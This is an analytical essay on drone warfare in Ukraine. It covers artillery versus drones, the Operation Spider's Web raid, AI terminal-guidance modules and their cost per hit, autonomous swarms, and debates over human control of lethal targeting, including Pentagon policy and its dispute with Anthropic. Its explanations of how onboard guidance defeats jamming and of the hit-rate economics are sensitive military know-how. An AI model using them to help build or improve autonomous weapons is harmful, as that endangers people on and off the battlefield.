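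Sanger's argument that Ukraine depended more on shells than on new technology has therefore held up only in part. In 2024 Ukraine fired more drones than shells of the most common large calibre, and drones helped it survive when Western supplies ran low. But Ukrainian commanders told Santora and colleagues that they still needed heavy artillery to protect their troops and hit command posts. A howitzer can keep firing in fog or heavy jamming, when many drone pilots can't fly. Drones also make each shell more effective, since a crew that can see where its first round lands may need only a few more.

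Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence institute, told Forces News that drones "are not a replacement for your high-end weapon systems". He thinks armies increasingly need drones to get those weapons through to their targets. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, is much more enthusiastic about drones but also accepts that Ukraine still depends on other weapons. They disagree over how much money and organisation armies should shift towards drones.

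### Has the American military changed?

Sanger doubted that the United States could move from expensive drones to disposable ones. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft, and let field commanders buy them directly. The results have been mixed. Michael Horowitz, in *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, cites reports that American units fared poorly against Ukrainian drone crews in an exercise in Germany. The Army then decided to phase out a specialised drone unit.

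After Ukrainian operators did well against a NATO formation in a 2025 exercise in Estonia, analysts warned that the exercise had involved far fewer drones than a real front and that people were drawing unreliable conclusions from the coverage. But criticism of Western readiness also comes from officials with little reason to flatter Ukraine. Jagran (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted in November 2026 that the United States had not been ready for modern drone warfare. Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, said that Ukraine had built "better weapons" on a smaller budget, according to The New Voice of Ukraine (2026).

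American officers sometimes answer that they would fight differently, with an air force that Ukraine lacks. Andreasen (2026), who lived in Kyiv and watched Ukrainian units at work, rejects this reply in *“We Fight Differently” Is Not a Plan*. The war with Iran supports his view, because American aircraft could bomb Iran heavily, yet cheap Iranian drones still struck American forces and their allies' infrastructure. Zagorodnyuk concludes that controlling the sky at 30,000 feet no longer guarantees control at 300 feet. Some of Ukraine's methods for stopping such drones now protect American bases in the Middle East.

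Curtis Buzzard, who led the American military's assistance group for Ukraine and made more than 30 trips there, still considers the pace of American and allied learning an open question. In *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, Buzzard (2026) points out that Russia is studying the same battlefield.

### Operation Spider's Web

On June 1, 2025, after a year and a half of preparation, Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia. The agents hid the drones in cargo trucks parked within a few miles of the runways. According to Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, Ukrainian operators launched them over Russia's mobile phone network. The bases were far from the front, where Russia's jamming was densest.

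Ukrainian sources said the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*. The Kyiv Independent (2025) reported that two American officials gave Reuters lower figures of up to 20 hit and around 10 destroyed. Cooper, Barnes and colleagues (2025) wrote the Times's main account of the raid without Sanger.

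Price comparisons for the raid can also mislead. American University (2025) compares a drone costing under $3,000 with a Tu-160 bomber costing about $250 million, but the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* found no satellite or video evidence that Ukraine had destroyed any Tu-160s. At $3,000 each, the 117 drones would have cost about $351,000, not counting the trucks, the agents and eighteen months of secret work. Even with those costs, Ukraine probably spent far less than the bombers it destroyed were worth. Surprise made much of that possible, and Russia can now move its aircraft, build shelters and put jammers around its bases. The United States also parks bombers in the open. An official at US Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear forces, told the Washington Examiner (2026) that the raid was "utterly eye-opening" and that the command's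 leaders were still discussing it more than a year later.

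## Autonomous drones and human control of lethal decisions

Sanger wrote about weapons that choose their own targets almost a year before *New Cold Wars* appeared. His Times article of May 2023, which The Japan Times also carried, opens with President Biden's restrictions on selling advanced computer chips to China. Sanger reported that officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council also hoped the restrictions would slow the Chinese military's development of AI weapons and give governments time to work out some rules.

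Some automatic weapons, such as the Patriot in its automatic mode, were already in service. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist who had advised the Pentagon, fought for an off switch in AI weapons. Pentagon officials objected that if Americans could turn a weapon off, an enemy could too. The objection was reasonable, because a remote switch needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or try to imitate. A time limit or boundary that the crew sets before launch needs no link, but it doesn't let anyone stop the weapon early if they notice a mistake after launch.

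John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, opposed a proposed six-month pause in developing more powerful AI models, arguing that America's rivals would carry on. This is an argument against pausing alone, but it does not rule out an agreement with rivals to pause together. No treaty on AI weapons existed, and nobody Sanger spoke to knew what a workable one would look like. Eric Schmidt raised the separate problem that an attack might come too fast for any person to decide how to respond.

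Hillis, Sherman and Schmidt were discussing AI in general, not the Ukrainian front. Even the Patriot example would apply wherever an army uses the system.

### Schmidt's plan for swarms

In the 2024 extract in the Australian Financial Review, Sanger wrote that by the autumn of 2023 Schmidt feared Ukraine's workshops would soon be outmatched. Russia had more people and was willing to lose them, oil prices were high, and China was selling parts to both sides. Schmidt began funding inexpensive autonomous drones that would take off in swarms and keep communicating with one another after losing their human operators. They were meant to learn to evade air defences and to reorganise when the Russians shot some down.

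Schmidt acknowledged, "There's an awful lot of moral issues here." Sanger added that it was far from clear the United States was ready for the targeting questions such fleets would bring. But he also wrote, in his own voice, that the drones Schmidt wanted to build "could revolutionise warfare". The extract reports no combat results.

### How a drone finishes an attack alone

Jamming can cut an FPV drone's radio link just as it nears the target. Terminal guidance addresses this by having the drone do the last part of the pilot's job. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews, describes a module from a Ukrainian company called The Fourth Law that consists of a camera and a small computer and costs $50 to $100. The pilot finds a truck on the video feed and flips a switch, and a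 red square appears around the truck. From then on, the drone needs no signal from the pilot. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline.

The drone may have to guide itself for only a few seconds. Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and a quadcopter flying at 70 miles an hour covers 300 metres in about ten seconds. Onboard guidance also helps against moving targets, because the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. In two seconds, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour moves more than 30 metres.

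Sanger's colleague C. J. Chivers watched a similar module at work for The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), also online in full as *Ukranian Drones*. In a field in western Ukraine, a test pilot locked an unarmed drone onto a moving SUV and took his hands off the controls. The drone repeatedly dived at the car, whatever its driver did, and each time the pilot took over just before impact. When he turned the drone around, the cursor showed that he could lock onto the van he was sitting in. The software could follow whatever he selected, so he had to make sure it was an enemy. The test was easy, with one slow car in daylight and no trees or power lines in the way.

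As software takes over more of the attack, the last human decision comes earlier.

| Arrangement | What the software does | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | Helps keep the aircraft stable | The pilot steers into the target, and can turn away while the link works |
| Terminal guidance | Follows a locked target and flies the final stretch | The pilot locks the target, and can override while the link works |
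| Target recognition with terminal guidance | Also marks possible targets on the screen | The pilot accepts or rejects a marked target |
| Automatic target selection | Searches an area, picks a target and attacks | Someone sets the area and type of target and launches the drone |
| Autonomous swarm | Also divides targets among several drones | Someone launches the group, unless its designers add an approval step |
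| Patriot in automatic mode | Selects incoming missiles or aircraft and fires | The crew turns the mode on, and a supervisor can cancel |

If jamming cuts the link after a pilot has locked a target, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. When a drone selects its own targets, losing the link may mean that nobody sees the target before the drone strikes. This difference matters because recognition software makes mistakes. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* described software that classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, and the Ukrainians concluded that a person must confirm each target, which the interviewee said was more for safety than for ethical reasons.

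### What each hit costs

The cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that hit. Operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. With autonomous navigation the figure was 70 to 80 per cent. Taking the middle of each range, and adding a $100 module to the $350 drone from the Kyiv workshop, gives:

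- Typical pilot: $350 ÷ 0.125 = $2,800 per hit
- Highly skilled pilot: $350 ÷ 0.40 = $875 per hit
- Drone with the module: $450 ÷ 0.75 = $600 per hit

The module saves $2,200 per hit for a typical pilot but only $275 for a very good one. With a typical pilot, it would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate from 12.5 to just over 16 per cent, so it would still save money if manufacturers had exaggerated its performance considerably. With a very good pilot, the rate would have to rise from 40 to more than 51 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore comes from making ordinary soldiers effective, and instructors can teach them the autonomous functions in a day or less.

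The 70 to 80 per cent figure deserves some caution because Bondar's interviewees included companies that sell the technology, and because a "hit" meant landing within a reasonable radius, not necessarily on a tank's weak spot. Bondar writes in her summary that autonomy makes success three to four times more likely, but that fits only the top of her 10 to 20 per cent baseline; from 10 per cent, the gain would be at least sevenfold. War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, reports a much smaller improvement, from 30–50 per cent to about 80, because it starts from a rate that CSIS found only among highly skilled pilots.

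### From prototypes to daily use

On June 2, 2025, the day after Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, reported that neither army was using AI drones at scale (Stepanenko, 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*). (Ukraine said the drones in the raid had used AI to find and strike aircraft when they lost their signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.) Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for nearly two years called the technology "raw". He said FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away, while CSIS had reported an average of one kilometre in combat.

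Stepanenko also noted that the Russians had placed jammers along the front line as well as around the targets. A ten-second lock does not help if a drone loses contact with its pilot soon after launch, long before it has a target to lock onto. Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones instead.

In December 2025, Chivers reported that drones with autonomous features were in daily combat use. His main example was the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from Schmidt's venture, which has operated under names including White Stork, Project Eagle and Swift Beat. Near the village of Borysivka, Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones heading for a warehouse where Ukrainian soldiers believed a Russian drone team was sheltering. A pilot called Lipa then flew a Bumblebee towards it. His navigator checked the picture against a map and agreed it was the right building, and Lipa locked on. The drone lost its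 connection during the dive but still hit the wall, though nobody knew whether it had hurt any Russians.

In April 2025, two Bumblebees stopped a moving armoured vehicle that carried both a jammer and heavy anti-drone protection. The first hit the vehicle without stopping it, so a kill may take more than one drone, and cost more, even when each drone hits its target. A Russian analyst who studied the Bumblebee wrote that there were "no effective countermeasures against it". The maker's pamphlet advertises a direct-hit rate above 70 per cent. But early models had no night cameras, and a Ukrainian captain whose brigade flies them told Chivers that AI weapons in general tend to be brittle and less accurate than a skilled pilot.

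The Bumblebee keeps attacking after its operator has lost contact, which fulfils one part of the plan Sanger described, but it doesn't fulfil the part about swarms. In one attack, three Bumblebees and an ordinary FPV drone destroyed a howitzer in a log-roofed bunker. One Bumblebee set fire to the netting, another broke the roof, the FPV drone flew in, and the third Bumblebee scattered mines around the site. The brigade timed the strikes two minutes or less apart, and people, rather than the drones, planned the sequence.

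Pasika, a system from another Ukrainian company, comes closer. One pilot can use it to launch dozens of drones, send them to a point on the map and keep them hovering there. The drones work out their positions from differences in the arrival times of radio signals from several known places, so they don't need satellites. But at the training session Chivers attended, pilots were to take over and fly each drone to its target by hand. In a true swarm, the drones would divide the targets among themselves, for instance by comparing battery levels and distances.

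Chivers's findings are compatible with Stepanenko's. By the end of 2025 one company had supplied more than 50,000 terminal-guidance modules, and another, X-Drone, more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. Together these equal only about 4 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones that, by CSIS's count, Ukraine built in 2024. Other companies sold similar equipment, but Chivers found that drones under full human control were far more common and caused most of the wounds.

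Autonomous functions spread further in 2026. In May, Euromaidan Press reported that Ukrainian drones with AI targeting were hitting Russian supply vans despite jamming. In July, *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) described Ukrainian forces retaking ground with air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming. At the end of October, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported that both armies were using AI-powered drones. Stepanenko's verdict therefore no longer describes the front. These reports are much weaker evidence that machines now choose which people to kill, because many "AI drones" only follow a target that a pilot has picked.

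The exceptions are hard to verify. In May 2025, a Ukrainian radio expert described a Russian swarm drone that reportedly selected its own targets and needed no final approval, and the Russians were launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six. X-Drone's founder told Chivers that his company's quadcopters could attack soldiers with or without a person in the loop, and could hunt alone if communications failed. Chivers could not establish whether any had done so.

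### The arguments over letting machines choose

Ukraine's strongest argument for autonomy is its shortage of soldiers. A drone operator quoted in Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said one person could control strikes on several targets at once. Operators could also work farther from the front, where a Russian unit called Rubicon hunts them. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told Chivers that the country must field many AI drones quickly or risk defeat.

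Autonomy is easier to justify in air defence than in drones that hunt soldiers. Schmidt's venture also makes Merops, an interceptor that rams the Shahed drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Fedorov said it hit as many as 95 per cent of its targets. A Shahed carries no crew, so shooting one down kills nobody aboard, though the software could mistake another aircraft for a Shahed, and wreckage may fall on people below. A drone that hunts soldiers may attack someone who is surrendering or wounded, or who isn't a soldier.

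Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots Campaign, would forbid machines from ever selecting targets, which he calls "a moral line that should not be crossed". He thinks a program that applies rules to sensor data should not determine who dies, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting". Some weapons makers are uneasy too. "I think we created the monster," said Nazar Bigun, whose company made the module in the SUV test.

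Schmidt told a Stanford audience in 2024 that such weapons could make invading a country by land practically impossible. Chivers counters with the example of Richard Gatling, who hoped in 1877 that his rapid-firing gun would save lives by making large armies unnecessary. Schmidt's argument also depends on defenders gaining more than attackers, but Russia is building the same drones.

In September 2025, President Zelensky warned of drones that could attack people without direct human involvement and called the arms race the most destructive in history, according to NPR's *Ukraine issues a stark warning about a global arms race*. A year later, he warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. Yet his government encourages the technology, and its white paper on military AI, which has no legal force, says it aims not to limit development. He can consistently want rules for everyone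 while refusing to disarm alone, a position Sherman's argument also allows.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition covers the last three rows of the table above. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

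It also doesn't define "appropriate", as Chivers points out. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds within a certain square kilometre during the next twenty minutes. One lawyer could say that the commander exercised judgement by choosing the place, the time and the type of target. Another could say that someone must look at the particular tank, in case it is flying a white flag or a family is sheltering beside it. The wording doesn't settle which of them is right. Sanger quotes the phrase as a Pentagon assurance and doesn't explain how much it leaves open.

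The 2023 directive was still the Pentagon's policy when Chivers wrote. A long Times article on military AI from August 2026, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), mentions no revision, which is modest evidence that the wording still stood. But the priorities around it have changed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that, according to The Cipher Brief, said moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. Sherman made much the same argument in 2023.

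A month later the Pentagon was in open dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude it was using through Maven. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit the use of their models for "all lawful purposes", Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Hegseth replied that Raytheon doesn't tell the military how to use its missiles, and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, Fortune (2026) reported. By August officials said they had nearly finished, though the National Security Agency was still using an Anthropic model experimentally and the Air Force had told contractors to wait before removing the company's software.

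Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended autonomous weapons to Pirate Wires with the example of a space-based shield against missiles flying at five times the speed of sound. Such a missile covers 100 kilometres in about a minute. Schmidt raised this problem in 2023, and it is a good reason to automate missile defence. This reasoning hardly applies to a quadcopter hunting infantry, because a pilot often has time to look at the target.

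Sanger's clearest statement about a limit on AI concerns nuclear weapons. In his May 2024 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, he welcomed the first American talks with China on AI safety and suggested asking whether both countries would keep AI "a million miles away" from nuclear command and control. He called these "good conversations to have", but said he could not imagine having them with Russia. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not cover drones.
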